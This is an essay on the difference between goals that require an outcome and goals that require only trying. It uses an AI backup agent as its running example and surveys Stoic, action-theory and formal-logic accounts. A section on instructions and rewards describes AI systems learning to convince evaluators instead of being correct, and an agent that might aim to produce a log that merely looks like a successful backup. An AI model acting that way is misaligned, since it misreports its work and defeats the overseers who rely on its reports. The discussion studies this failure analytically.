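# Having to achieve an outcome and having only to try: two kinds of goal for an agent

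## The two kinds of goal

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects them to lead to. A person is an agent, and so, for most purposes, is a piece of software that books flights or repairs code. A goal's success condition is what must be true for the agent to have met the goal. An agent with an *outcome goal* succeeds only if a stated outcome A comes about. An agent with an *attempt goal* succeeds by trying to bring A about, whether or not A follows. Anyone who writes an objective for a capable AI agent picks one of these kinds of goal, knowingly or not. An agent with an outcome goal may pursue A no matter what harm that causes, while one with an attempt goal may make a token effort and stop.

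Suppose an administrator wants a backup of the company's database before she replaces a server overnight. At ten in the evening she gives an AI agent access to the database and a spare disk, along with one of two orders: "See that a complete copy of the database exists at midnight" or "Try to make a complete copy by midnight." Assume for now that the agent takes the order as its goal exactly as worded. The copying goes well until 11.59, when the spare disk fails with a few files still to write.

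If the agent had to ensure that a complete copy existed at midnight, it failed, despite two hours of competent work. It would also have failed if it had finished the copy at 11.30 and then lost it when the disk broke. If the agent only had to try, it succeeded, at least in most senses of "try", because it set out to make the copy and kept working until the disk broke.

The success conditions can come apart in the opposite direction too. Imagine that the agent sits idle all evening while one of the administrator's colleagues happens to copy the whole database onto another machine. A complete copy exists at midnight, so the agent with the outcome goal has what it was after. The agent with the attempt goal doesn't, since it never tried. (An administrator who wants the agent itself to make the copy can write that into A. The copy would still have to exist.)

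Lawyers draw much the same distinction. In its principles for international commercial contracts, UNIDROIT (2016), the intergovernmental institute for the unification of private law, separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A duty of best efforts requires a party to make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Unless the law excuses it, a backup firm that promised a copy is in breach when the disk fails at 11.59, while a firm that promised its best efforts may well not be.

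Computer science has a similar distinction, though the match is looser. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which introduced a programming language called GOAL, separates a "goal-to-be", a state the agent wants to hold, from a "goal-to-do", a sequence of actions or a plan. A goal-to-be is an outcome goal, but a goal-to-do is not quite an attempt goal. An attempt goal always mentions the outcome A, because trying is always trying to do something in particular, whereas a goal-to-do need not mention any outcome. A program can run through a list of commands with no representation of what they are for.

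### Plans, means and expected utility

A plan is a course of action that an agent chooses to reach a goal. The agent's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake, and anything it does for the sake of something else is a *means*. If an agent's final goal is for the copy to exist, clearing space on the spare disk and doing the copying are both means. An *outcome agent* has an outcome goal as its final goal, and an *attempt agent* has an attempt goal as its final goal.

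Plans can fail, so an agent needs a way to rank them. The usual way is by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability given the plan.

EU(plan) = Σ P(result given the plan) × U(result)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather, so the expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the values are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has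 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one result is than another, as well as on which is better.

The same calculation works for the backup. The outcome agent gets a utility of 1 if a complete copy exists at midnight and 0 if none does. Suppose that copying to one disk works 95 times in 100, and copying to two disks works 99 times in 100. The expected utilities are then 0.95 and 0.99, the same as the probabilities that a complete copy exists at midnight. The attempt agent gets a utility of 1 for having tried, so we can't calculate its expected utilities until we specify which plans count as trying.

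*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends. It also discusses four challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. None of these is a problem for an example with two possible results and known odds.

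### Trying as a means and trying as the goal

An obvious objection is that the outcome agent, too, can only try. It can't produce a copy just by deciding that there will be one. It can only form a plan that ought to lead to a copy, carry out the plan, and hope that the disk doesn't fail. It is then unclear how its goal differs from that of an agent that only has to try.

The premise of the objection is right. *Are you trying?*, an essay on the philosophy of action, quotes Brian O'Shaughnessy's argument that no situation "bears a charmed life". He argues that something freakish can always go wrong, so trying is part of all intentional action. Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, calls this claim the Ubiquity Thesis. Some philosophers reject it because they think it is appropriate to speak of trying only where success is doubtful or difficult, so a healthy person who raises an arm doesn't normally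 try to raise it. But disks are unreliable enough to leave some doubt, so the outcome agent tries to make the copy on either view.

The outcome agent tries as a means to getting a copy, whereas the attempt agent's goal is the trying itself. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, find it plausible that in the standard case people try to do something because they take trying to be a necessary means to doing it. They also describe cases in which the reasons for trying differ from the reasons for succeeding. A person who is certain that a brick wall won't budge can still try to push it over for exercise, while very much wanting it to stay up. Or suppose you play chess against a friend who is a 99% favourite to win. Your friend would be devastated to lose, and equally devastated to notice that you were holding back, so it makes sense to try your hardest to win while hoping that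 you don't.

Ludwig adapts a similar case from an argument by Alfred Mele. Somebody promises you a million euros if you try to run a mile in under five minutes, and will pay whether or not you manage it. You have an excellent reason to try, but apparently no reason to run the mile in that time.

In each of these cases, the attempt is a means to something else. The wall-pusher wants exercise, the chess player wants a happy friend, and the runner wants the money. These cases are useful because each agent tries to achieve A for some reason other than achieving A. For an attempt agent in the strict sense, the attempt itself is the final goal.

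These differences may not show in what the agent does. An outcome agent and an attempt agent can issue the same commands in the same order from 10.00 until 11.59, so the administrator who reads the log of those two hours can't tell which kind she had.

### Four readings of "try"

What the attempt agent has to do depends on what "try" means, and ordinary English uses the word loosely. Holguín and Lederman give the example of someone who promises a friend to try to climb Mount Everest, trains hard, buys plane tickets to Nepal, and then has to cancel because of a pandemic. If a stranger asks whether this person has ever tried to climb Everest, "yes" is misleading. But if the friend asks "Did you even try?", "Of course I did" seems true. Holguín and Lederman can leave open whether the meaning of "try" changes between the two conversations or only what a listener would infer from it, but someone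 writing an objective has to choose a meaning, because the same work may meet the goal under one meaning and not under another. There are at least four candidate meanings.

On the *token reading*, trying A means doing anything at all with the aim of A. Philosophers of action usually study something close to this. Holguín and Lederman deliberately use "try" so permissively that any amount of effort could be enough, and Ludwig argues that "she tried to open the door" just means that she did something with the intention of opening it. On this reading, the backup agent could issue a single copy command, get an error message, and be done at a minute past ten.

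On the stricter *procedure reading*, trying A means carrying out a stated course of action or putting in a stated amount of effort. Criminal law is close to this reading, since, as Holguín and Lederman note, a legal attempt requires certain recognised steps and not just mental preparation. UNIDROIT's duty of best efforts also fits, with the amount of effort determined by the standard of the reasonable person. (Computer scientists use "best-effort strategy" differently, to mean a strategy that no other strategy beats.) The backup agent would run the routine it has on file and then stop, whatever the result. The routine might be to copy the database, compare the copy with the original and retry once on error. If the routine includes the comparison and the disk fails before the agent reaches that step, even the attempt is incomplete at 11.59.

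On the *threshold reading*, trying to achieve A means raising the probability of A to a stated level. Yudkowsky's essay *Trying to Try* uses this reading when it contrasts wanting to flip a switch with wanting a 97.2% probability of flipping it. If the level is 95%, the backup agent would look for a plan that reaches it, find that the single spare disk is enough, and carry out that plan. The failure at 11.59 is then within the 5% chance of failure that the goal allowed.

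If the spare disk is old and no plan reaches 95%, the agent can't try in this sense, whatever it does. We also have to specify which probability counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists often treat probability as the agent's own degree of confidence, but they can also treat it as objective chance, or as the confidence that the evidence warrants. An agent that badly overrates the disk may therefore have tried according to its own confidence but not according to objective chance.

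The *maximising reading* is the most demanding. Trying A means choosing the available action that makes A most probable, which is roughly what people mean when they tell someone to try as hard as possible. The backup agent would use both disks, because 99% beats 95%, and would switch to any better plan it found. The outcome agent would pick the same plan in this example, but the two differ in what counts as success. If both disks die at 11.59, the maximising attempt agent has still met its goal, while the outcome agent hasn't. The maximising reading also depends heavily on what counts as "available", which may or may not include deleting someone else's files to make room.

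### Goal, instruction and reward

So far the agent has taken the administrator's order as its goal, but a real AI system may not. The *instruction* is what a person tells the agent to do. The *reward* is a score that a training process computes from the agent's behaviour and uses to adjust the agent, usually long before anyone gives it this instruction. The *goal* is what the agent actually pursues, which people have to infer from what it does across many situations. Each of the three can concern the outcome or the attempt.

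| | Concerned with the outcome | Concerned with the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "See that a complete copy exists at midnight." | "Try to make a complete copy by midnight." |
| Reward | A script looks for a complete copy at midnight and scores 1 if it finds one. | A grader reads the log and scores 1 if the agent followed the backup routine. |
| Goal | That a complete copy exists | To have tried to make one |

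That makes eight combinations, and the three agree in only two of them. For example, an administrator might tell an agent to "try" to make copies when its training rewarded only finished copies. She could then predict little from the wording of her order about what the agent will do when the disk fails.

Instructions are often unclear, even between people who share a language and a profession. UNIDROIT lists factors for deciding which kind of duty a contract contains: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, how risky reaching the result normally is, and how much the other party can influence performance. Copying a database is routine work with little risk of failure, so the duty is plausibly to produce the copy, however the administrator phrased it. If she also supplied an old disk and refused to let anyone replace it, that is a reason to read the duty as one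 of best efforts.

The reward can fail to match what its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term *goal misspecification* for cases where a developer or user gives a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they meant. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may likewise reward agents built on language models for appearing correct rather than for completing the task, and that in a long task even a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices. In the backup case, an agent rewarded by a grader who reads only the logs might learn neither goal in the table, and instead aim to produce a log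 that looks like a successful backup.

Even a well-chosen reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. In another experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent drew the wrong general lesson from its training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal account of how this can happen. Some training environments are ambiguous between goals, meaning that an agent could pursue either goal and do equally well on the training objective. An agent trained in such an environment may remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal.

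Outcome goals and attempt goals are easy to confuse when every attempt succeeds. Suppose the backup agent trains on a thousand nights, follows the routine on each of them, and never meets a faulty disk. Every attempt produces a complete copy, so the script that looks for a copy and the grader who reads the log give identical scores. An agent that wants the copy and an agent that wants to have followed the routine would both earn full marks, so training on these scores would not favor either goal. Distinguishing the two agents requires nights when the disk fails.

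## Philosophical arguments about trying and succeeding

### The doctor and the orator

If a doctor's job is to cure people, luck can make a bad doctor succeed and a good one fail, because a patient can recover despite the doctor's mistakes or die despite faultless treatment. This makes it hard to say what a doctor's job is. Aristotle, in *Topics*, judges doctors by their methods instead. He writes that a doctor won't use every method to heal, nor an orator every method to persuade, but we say that they have an adequate grasp of their art if they omit none of the available means.

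Aristotle argues in the *Rhetoric* that the function of rhetoric is to find the means of coming as near to persuasion as the circumstances allow, not simply to persuade. Likewise, the function of medicine is to move the patient as far as possible towards health, so a doctor can give excellent treatment to someone who will never be well.

Aristotle holds that the end of medicine is health, not just the attempt to heal. Klein (2014) explains in *Of Archery and Virtue* that Aristotle separates the *function* of an art like medicine, which is the work the practitioner controls, from its *end*, which is the result the work is for. According to Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, Aristotle even thinks that medicine aims at health without limit, so the art itself doesn't determine how far anyone should pursue health. A doctor decides on the treatment. She can't *decide*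 to heal her patient, because healing him isn't up to her, but Aristotle considers it rational for her to want him healed.

Aristotle's doctor has an outcome goal, but we grade her on the attempt. Klein suggests that people first drew such distinctions in order to say when a craftsman has mastered a craft. If a shoemaker has good leather and makes a bad shoe, he is a bad shoemaker. We learn much less about a doctor from a patient's death. Ancient writers grouped medicine with navigation as *stochastic* skills, after the Greek word for aiming. Someone practising one of these can fail despite flawless work, or get the result without any skill. One ancient example of a lucky result is a likeness of the god Pan that appeared by chance in the stone quarries at Chios.

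### The Stoic archer

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, went further than Aristotle. They held that virtue is the only good and is enough for a happy life. They called things like health and wealth "indifferent" because they thought these make no difference to happiness. This view is attractive because it makes happiness entirely up to the agent, since no illness or shipwreck can take it away.

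But the Stoics also thought that a virtuous person looks after her health. In Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (Loeb Classical Library translation, 1931), the Roman statesman Cato explains why. If health and sickness did not differ at all, nobody would have a reason to choose between them, and wisdom would have no function. So the Stoics gave health a moderate value, enough to make it "preferred" but not good. *Stoic Values* describes the resulting puzzle: everything except virtue is indifferent, yet virtue consists partly in a tendency to choose some indifferent things.

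In Cicero, Cato answers with the example of a man trying to aim a spear or arrow straight at a mark. The man's ultimate goal is to do all he can to aim straight, while hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, credits this comparison to Antipater of Tarsus, who led the Stoic school in the second century BC. Antipater held that the goal of life is to do everything in one's power to obtain the things that accord with nature, such as health. Cicero later reports this doctrine in the same work as Cato's example, without naming Antipater, as the view that doing everything to obtain these things, even without success, is the only thing desirable for its own sake.

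An archer of this kind is an attempt agent in the strict sense. If a gust of wind carries off a perfect shot, she has still achieved everything she was after. (Since she has to do everything in her power, her goal also uses something like the maximising reading of "try".)

### Why aim at a target that doesn't matter?

The strongest ancient critic of this view was Carneades (214–129/8 BC), head of Plato's Academy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had studied with Diogenes of Babylon, the fifth head of the Stoic school. Klein reconstructs his argument from Cicero's reports. Carneades starts from the premise that no skill is concerned only with itself. Medicine is the skill of health and navigation is the skill of steering a ship, so if wisdom is the skill of living, it too must be concerned with something outside itself.

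That premise leaves the Stoics with a dilemma. They say that a virtuous person works to obtain health and similar things, which may be worth having for their own sake. If they are, and the Stoics include them in happiness along with virtue, then bad luck can spoil a virtuous person's happiness, as Aristotle thought and the Stoics denied. If the Stoics leave them out, a rational person has two ultimate ends, happiness and things like health, but Greek ethics, including Stoic ethics, allowed only one.

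The archer example offers a solution, because the archer has a single end, which is to aim well. But this is a strange description of archery, and Plutarch ridiculed the Stoics for it in his dialogue *On Common Conceptions*, more than two centuries after Carneades. An ordinary archer does everything he can in order to hit the target, while the Stoic archer apparently does everything he can to hit the target in order to have done everything he can.

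Suppose a woman has lost her keys and searches the house all morning, while insisting that finding them makes no difference to her. She looks under the sofa and in her coat pockets but not on the roof, and the obvious explanation is that the keys are less likely to be there. But that only seems like a reason to search elsewhere if finding them matters. Without some interest in finding the keys, it's hard to see what makes one search better than another.

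The Stoics' first answer was to deny Carneades's premise that every skill has an external end. In Cicero, Cato says that wisdom is more like acting and dancing than like medicine or navigation. The end of dancing is the dancing itself, not something it produces. Actions that come from virtue are likewise right from the moment they begin, not because they turn out well. This is a good answer to the premise, but it's less helpful with the keys, because the Stoic archer, unlike a dancer, has a target.

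Games are a better comparison, and Klein points out that the Stoics used them too. Epictetus, who taught in the first and second centuries AD and whom Klein quotes, says that Socrates at his trial was like a man playing ball, where the ball was imprisonment, exile and drinking poison. A good player handles the ball with great care but is indifferent to the ball itself. Klein connects this with a modern account by Thomas Hurka, who argues that the value of playing a game depends on the process of pursuing its goal, not on the value of the goal. For example, getting a small ball into a shallow hole in the ground from 220 yards away in a single stroke may be valuable, even though there is nothing valuable about the ball being in the hole.

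I think games are enough to defeat the charge that the Stoic archer makes no sense.

A golfer can have good reason to aim at the hole even if the game is the only reason to want the ball there. So the value of an attempt doesn't have to come from the value of the outcome. But playing golf still requires aiming at the hole, and the outcome determines which strokes are good.

The comparison works less well when we ask why the Stoic aims at health and not at sickness. The rules of golf set an arbitrary target, but the Stoics hold that health accords with nature and so has some value. In the fourth book of *De Finibus*, Cicero objects to Cato that the Stoics deny that health is to be desired but admit that it may be chosen. If its value is a reason to choose health, why isn't it also a reason to be pleased about getting it? A Stoic can consistently reply that this value only guides choices, but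 that would be an unusual kind of value, and the example of the archer gives us no reason to believe in it.

Modern scholars disagree about the purpose of the archer example. Many, including Terence Irwin and Brad Inwood, think that the Stoics modelled virtue on stochastic skills. Klein thinks that Carneades, not the Stoics, made this comparison, and that Cicero's archer is part of the Stoic reply. On his reading, the passage describes an exceptional archer who intends only to aim well, unlike ordinary archers, who want to hit their targets. Klein admits that the Latin is confusing and may be corrupt, but his reading fits Cato's remark a few lines later that wisdom isn't like medicine or navigation.

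The Stoics identified the goal of life with living in agreement with nature, with living virtuously, and with rationally selecting what accords with nature. Striker (1996), in *Antipater, or the art of living*, observes that none of these claims is self-evident, and that the ancient reports mostly omit the justifications or only hint at them. The archer illustrates how selecting well could be someone's whole goal, but whether it should be depends on those missing justifications.

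### Two targets and one hit

Carneades and the Stoics argued about what makes an attempt worth making. Philosophers of action have asked instead whether trying to do something requires intending to do it. Michael Bratman's "Two Faces of Intention" (1984) contains the best-known case. Bratman argues against what he calls the *Simple View*, that anyone who does A intentionally must have intended to do A.

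Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game, she tries to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that hitting either target ends both games, and if she is about to hit both targets at the same moment, both games shut down and she hits neither. She knows this, so she knows that she can hit either target but not both. The targets are hard to hit, and she decides to go for each of them anyway. She hits the first target in just the way she was trying to.

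Her decision is sensible. Suppose each missile has a 20% chance of being on course, independently of the other. If she plays one game, she has a 20% chance of a hit. If she plays both, she hits a target if exactly one missile is on course, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The chance of a shutdown is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. More generally, if each missile has probability *p* of being on course, playing both games gives her a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*) of hitting a target, which is greater than *p* whenever *p* is between 0 and one half.

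Bratman's argument then goes as follows:

1. The player hits the first target intentionally. She wanted to hit it, and she did so by using her skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intended to hit the first target.
3. Her attitude to the second target was just the same, so she intended to hit that one too.
4. A rational person's intentions have to be consistent, in the sense that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. The player believes that she can't hit both targets, so if she intends to hit each, she is irrational.
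5. But she isn't irrational, so the Simple View is false.

The fourth step relies on the role of intentions in planning. If you intend to be in Paris on Tuesday, you can book a hotel there and turn down a dinner in Rome. You couldn't plan like this if you also intended to be in Rome on Tuesday. Trying doesn't have to support plans in the same way. It isn't confused to apply for two jobs when you know you can take only one.

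A defender of the Simple View has at least two replies. One is that the player intends only to hit one target or the other, and that this is all she does intentionally. But her left hand is following one particular target, and if she had been playing only that game, we would readily say that she hit it intentionally. The other reply is to reject the fourth step and accept that rational people can have intentions they know they can't all carry out, but intentions would then be much less useful for planning.

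The player tries to hit the first target and tries to hit the second, but she doesn't try to hit both together. That would be foolish, because the machines shut down if she comes close to hitting both. So a person can rationally make two attempts that she knows can't both succeed, and we have to describe each attempt by its own target.

### Trying what you believe to be impossible

Bratman's player at least thinks that she might hit each target. Frederick Adams argued that trying requires some belief of this kind, because nobody can try to do something they believe is impossible. Ludwig (1995) disagrees in *Trying the Impossible*. He defends what he calls the *autonomy thesis*, that people can intend to do something they believe is impossible, and he thinks the same is true of trying.

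In Ludwig's main example, an office worker who has never played softball believes that he can't possibly hit a ball 50 metres. A friend keeps telling him that he could if he only tried. Fed up, he sets out to show that he can't do it even if he tries as hard as he can. The friend throws a soft pitch, the office worker swings hard, and the ball goes 55 metres. He does this consistently, so the first hit wasn't a fluke. It seems that he tried to hit the ball over 50 metres and succeeded, despite believing that he couldn't.

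To take up the challenge, he had to try to hit the ball over 50 metres, not just try to swing hard or go through the motions. He wanted to prove a point, and the friend's claim was about what would happen if he really tried, so he could prove it only by really trying. Someone could still suspect that, deep down, he thought he had a small chance, but nothing in the example requires that, and people do accept challenges like this one.

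Ludwig takes a second example from "The Ledge", a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall in which the tide strands a fisherman on a rock with his son and nephew. As the water rises, the fisherman wedges his feet into a crevice and holds his son up on his shoulders. He knows they will both drown. Ludwig thinks it would be absurd to deny that the fisherman is trying to save the boy, and just as absurd to insist that he must have deluded himself about the odds.

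The two examples support the claim about trying better than the claim about intending. In the softball case, Ludwig uses the Simple View to infer "he intended to" from "he hit it over 50 metres intentionally", and Bratman argues against the Simple View with his video game example. Someone who sides with Bratman can agree that the office worker tried to hit the ball that far but deny that he intended to. Ludwig also holds that trying requires intending, but that is a further premise, and Bratman's player is a reason to doubt it.

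### What makes an action an attempt at A

Adams had a good reason for insisting that trying requires some belief in success. He wanted to explain what makes an action an attempt at one thing and not at another. If people can try to do what they believe to be impossible, we need another explanation of why Ludwig can't try to fly across the Atlantic by typing the abstract of his paper.

According to Ludwig, Adams holds that an activity counts as trying to do A if the agent intends to do A, the intention causes the activity in the right way, and the agent doesn't believe that the activity has no chance of bringing about A. By the third condition, someone who believes that typing can't get them across the ocean isn't trying to cross it by typing. But Ludwig argues that the conditions count too many activities as trying. If the batter just holds the bat out over the plate instead of swinging,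 he isn't trying to hit the ball 50 metres, even if he thinks there is a tiny chance that it will bounce off the bat and travel that far.

Ludwig proposes instead that the agent must conceive of what he is doing as designed to bring about A. He compares attempts to wrenches. A badly made wrench that can't turn a bolt is still a wrench, because correcting a few defects would make it work. A steel sphere that the same factory makes by mistake is not even a defective wrench. Similarly, you can turn the key to try to start your car even if you think the battery is too low, because only a small change to the situation as you see it would make the key work. If you think the car has no engine, turning the key probably doesn't count as trying to start it.

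To this Ludwig adds what he calls the *least resistance principle*. Other things being equal, someone who is trying to bring about A takes what she believes to be the most effective means available. In symbols, if she believes that

P(A given X) ≫ P(A given Y)

and she can do either X or Y, then doing Y isn't trying to bring about A. Suppose that you have to give a lecture in 30 minutes. You could drive and certainly arrive on time, or you could run and perhaps make it, if you don't collapse first. If you set out on foot, Ludwig says, you aren't trying to get there on time. You look more like someone who wants to miss the lecture without appearing to.

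Ludwig has to qualify this principle. He allows people to avoid means they have reasons to avoid, such as murder, and he ignores small differences in probability when success is almost certain. Even with these qualifications, the principle fits badly with one of his examples. He says that sending $30 to UNICEF can count as trying to end world hunger, whereas making coffee in your kitchen can't. But if you have $30,000 in the bank, a larger donation would presumably be more effective, so unless you have good reasons to keep the money, the principle implies that giving $30 isn't an attempt. It may be better to say that you are trying, though not very hard. Ludwig doesn't claim to have sharp conditions for trying, and our ordinary concept probably doesn't have any.

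The softball case shows why no account can leave A out. If the friend had challenged the office worker to bunt (tap the ball so that it drops nearby), holding the bat over the plate would have been a good attempt, and the mighty swing wouldn't have been. The movements are the same in both versions, so we can't tell which movement is the attempt until we know what he is trying to do.

An agent's expectations matter less to whether the agent is trying. The office worker is trying even though he is sure that he will fail. The lecturer who sets out on foot may think she has a fair chance of arriving on time, but she isn't trying, because she has left the car at home.

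## Formal definitions of trying

### Logics of bringing about and attempting

Computer scientists who design systems of many software agents often have to describe what an agent does without knowing how it works inside. Some of them use logics of agency, which add symbols for action to ordinary logic. For a given agent, E(A) means that the agent brings it about that A, and Att(A) means that it attempts to bring it about that A. Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, gives two principles that connect these symbols:

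E(A) → A

E(A) → Att(A)

In words, if an agent brings about a complete copy of the database, then a complete copy exists, and the agent attempted to make one. Neither principle holds in reverse. Att(A) doesn't imply A, because attempts can fail. Even Att(A) and A together don't imply E(A), because an agent can try and fail while a colleague makes the copy.

An administrator could therefore give her backup agent any of three goals: A, E(A) or Att(A). If the agent sits idle while a colleague copies the database, only A is true. If the disk breaks at 11.59 and nobody else has made a copy, only Att(A) is true. If the agent's own copy survives until midnight, all three are true.

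Troquard also adopts the principle that an agent who brings about A and brings about B at the same moment brings about A-and-B. He has no such principle for attempts, and adding one would be a mistake, because Bratman's video game player tries to hit each of two targets but doesn't try to hit both.

The principle that E(A) implies Att(A) is doubtful if agents can bring things about by accident, because someone who accidentally deletes a file would then have attempted to delete it. To avoid this, we would have to restrict E to intentional actions or give up the principle. Troquard mentions the principle as an option but doesn't use it in his own system, which allows an agent to bring something about by accident.

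Troquard wants to keep a record of what each agent can do. In one version of his system, even an accidental success confirms that the agent can bring about A. A failed attempt disconfirms the ability, and the agent then counts as unable until there is a new confirmation. This rule is harsh on a backup agent with a bad disk. It resembles judging a doctor by her latest patient, which Aristotle had good reason to avoid. But Troquard lets the system's designer decide what counts as a confirmation or a disconfirmation, so a designer who wants to allow for luck can use a gentler rule.

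### What counts as an attempt

The principles above constrain attempts without defining them. Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, do give a definition. They model the world as a set of states with possible steps between them, and label each step with the agents who influence it. An agent attempts A in a given state if:

1. the agent is capable of A, which means that it controls facts that would make A true;
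2. the agent influences at least one step that leads to A; and
3. every step that the agent influences leads to A.

An agent is *in control* if it influences every possible step from the current state. It brings about A if it attempts A and is in control. Since action takes time in this model, A then holds in the next state.

Suppose the backup agent is writing the last files, and a colleague also has access to the disk. The agent might finish the copy alone, it might finish with the colleague's help, or the colleague might wipe the disk. The agent influences only the first two of these steps, and both lead to a complete copy, so it is attempting to make one. But it isn't in control, because the colleague can wipe the disk without it. If the colleague goes home, the agent influences every remaining step, so it brings about the copy.

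On this definition, attempts fail only when another agent interferes. Dignum and Dignum deliberately leave out failures due to chance. If the disk can break while the agent is writing to it, then one of the steps that the agent influences doesn't lead to a copy, and the agent isn't attempting to make one at all. (A modeller could treat the breakdown as a change that no agent influences, which the model allows, but it has no place for how likely the breakdown is.)

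They also leave out what goes on inside the agent, because an organisation can observe only its members' outward behaviour. This is why they require capability. If a university let a sociology lecturer teach a class on nuclear physics and he failed, they argue, we wouldn't call it a serious attempt, even if he sincerely meant to teach it. The agent doesn't have to know that it is capable, so Ludwig's office worker, who could hit the ball 50 metres but believed he couldn't, meets the requirement. The fisherman who holds his son above a tide that will drown them both does not. I would rather say the fisherman is trying, but an employer deciding who has done their job may reasonably want the stricter definition.

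*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen, 2011) defines an attempt at A as a choice that maximises the chance of A, given the agent's beliefs about what other agents are choosing at the same time. ("Stit" is short for "sees to it that".) Suppose the backup agent has time to copy to only one of two disks, and a colleague is about to erase one of them. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she will erase disk 1 and a 30% chance that she will erase disk 2. Copying to disk 2 therefore has a 70% chance of success, against 30% for disk 1, so only copying to disk 2 is an attempt. It is still an attempt if the colleague erases disk 2 and the copy is lost.

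Broersen's definition uses the maximising reading of "try", with probabilities taken from the agent's beliefs. It resembles Ludwig's principle that someone who is trying takes the most effective means available, but Ludwig makes an exception for people who avoid a means for a good reason, such as that it involves murder. Broersen's definition alone allows that exception only if the modeller leaves murder out of the agent's available choices.

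Other logicians focus on intention. *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action* (Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi, 2006) treats attempt as crucial for relating an agent's intentions to the actions it performs. *A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008) uses a logic of this kind to analyse how intentions change and how agents carry them out. This approach is closer to what philosophers of action study, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose intentions nobody can inspect. Dignum and Dignum accept that such logics are useful for describing attempts from the individual's point of view, but not from the organisation's.

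### Best-effort strategies

Another approach uses neither intentions nor probabilities. In *best-effort synthesis*, a computer takes a description of a goal and of the agent's surroundings, and works out a strategy by which the agent does its best to achieve the goal. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, treat the task as a game in which the agent acts, its environment reacts, and so on. The environment includes any people who might help or get in the way.

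An *agent strategy* σ gives the agent's next action after every possible sequence of states. An *environment strategy* γ gives the environment's reaction to every possible sequence of the agent's actions. Together, they produce a single course of events, Play(σ, γ). The goal is a formula in a logic of time, which can express conditions such as "the arch eventually stands" or "the door stays open until the arch stands". The rest of the definition is as follows:

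- σ₁ *dominates* σ₂ if, for every γ, Play(σ₁, γ) achieves the goal whenever Play(σ₂, γ) does.
- σ₁ *strictly dominates* σ₂ if σ₁ dominates σ₂ but σ₂ doesn't dominate σ₁.
- σ is a *best-effort strategy* if no agent strategy strictly dominates it.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more. In the backup example, if the only uncertainty is which of two disks work, each possibility counts as an environment strategy.

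| | Both disks work | Only disk 1 works | Only disk 2 works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to both | Success | Success | Success | Failure |
| Copy to disk 1 | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Copy to disk 2 | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Do nothing | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Copying to both disks strictly dominates every other strategy, so it is the only best-effort strategy. If there is time to copy to only one disk, the first row no longer applies. Copying to disk 1 and copying to disk 2 are then both best-effort strategies, because each succeeds in a case where the other fails.

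That remains true if disk 1 works 95 times in 100 and disk 2 works 10 times in 100. Copying to disk 2 may be silly, but no other strategy strictly dominates it. Broersen's definition would rule this choice out, assuming the agent knows the odds. The strategy most likely to succeed, however, is always a best-effort strategy in an example like this one, as long as each column has some chance of happening. A strategy that strictly dominated it would succeed in every column where it does and in another, so it would have a higher chance of success.

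### Doing your best is always possible

A strategy that achieves the goal against every environment strategy is a *winning strategy*. Often there isn't one. Standard methods for computing strategies then report that the goal can't be guaranteed and stop, even though a best-effort strategy always exists.

De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of position that an agent following a given strategy can be in partway through the game. The position is *winning* if the strategy will achieve the goal from there whatever the environment does, *pending* if it will do so against some environment strategies but not others, and *losing* if it can't do so against any. They prove that a strategy is best-effort exactly when it does as well as any strategy could in every position it can reach. Such a strategy guarantees the goal if it can, keeps the goal possible if it can't guarantee it, and may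 take any permitted action if the goal is out of reach.

We can therefore build a best-effort strategy by repairing any permitted strategy. If the strategy reaches a position where another would do better, we switch to the other from that position onwards. De Giacomo and colleagues show that repeating this, possibly without end, leads in the limit to a strategy that needs no further repairs.

Whenever a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning strategies. A winning strategy succeeds against every environment strategy, so no strategy can strictly dominate it. A strategy that isn't winning fails against at least one environment strategy, so any winning strategy strictly dominates it.

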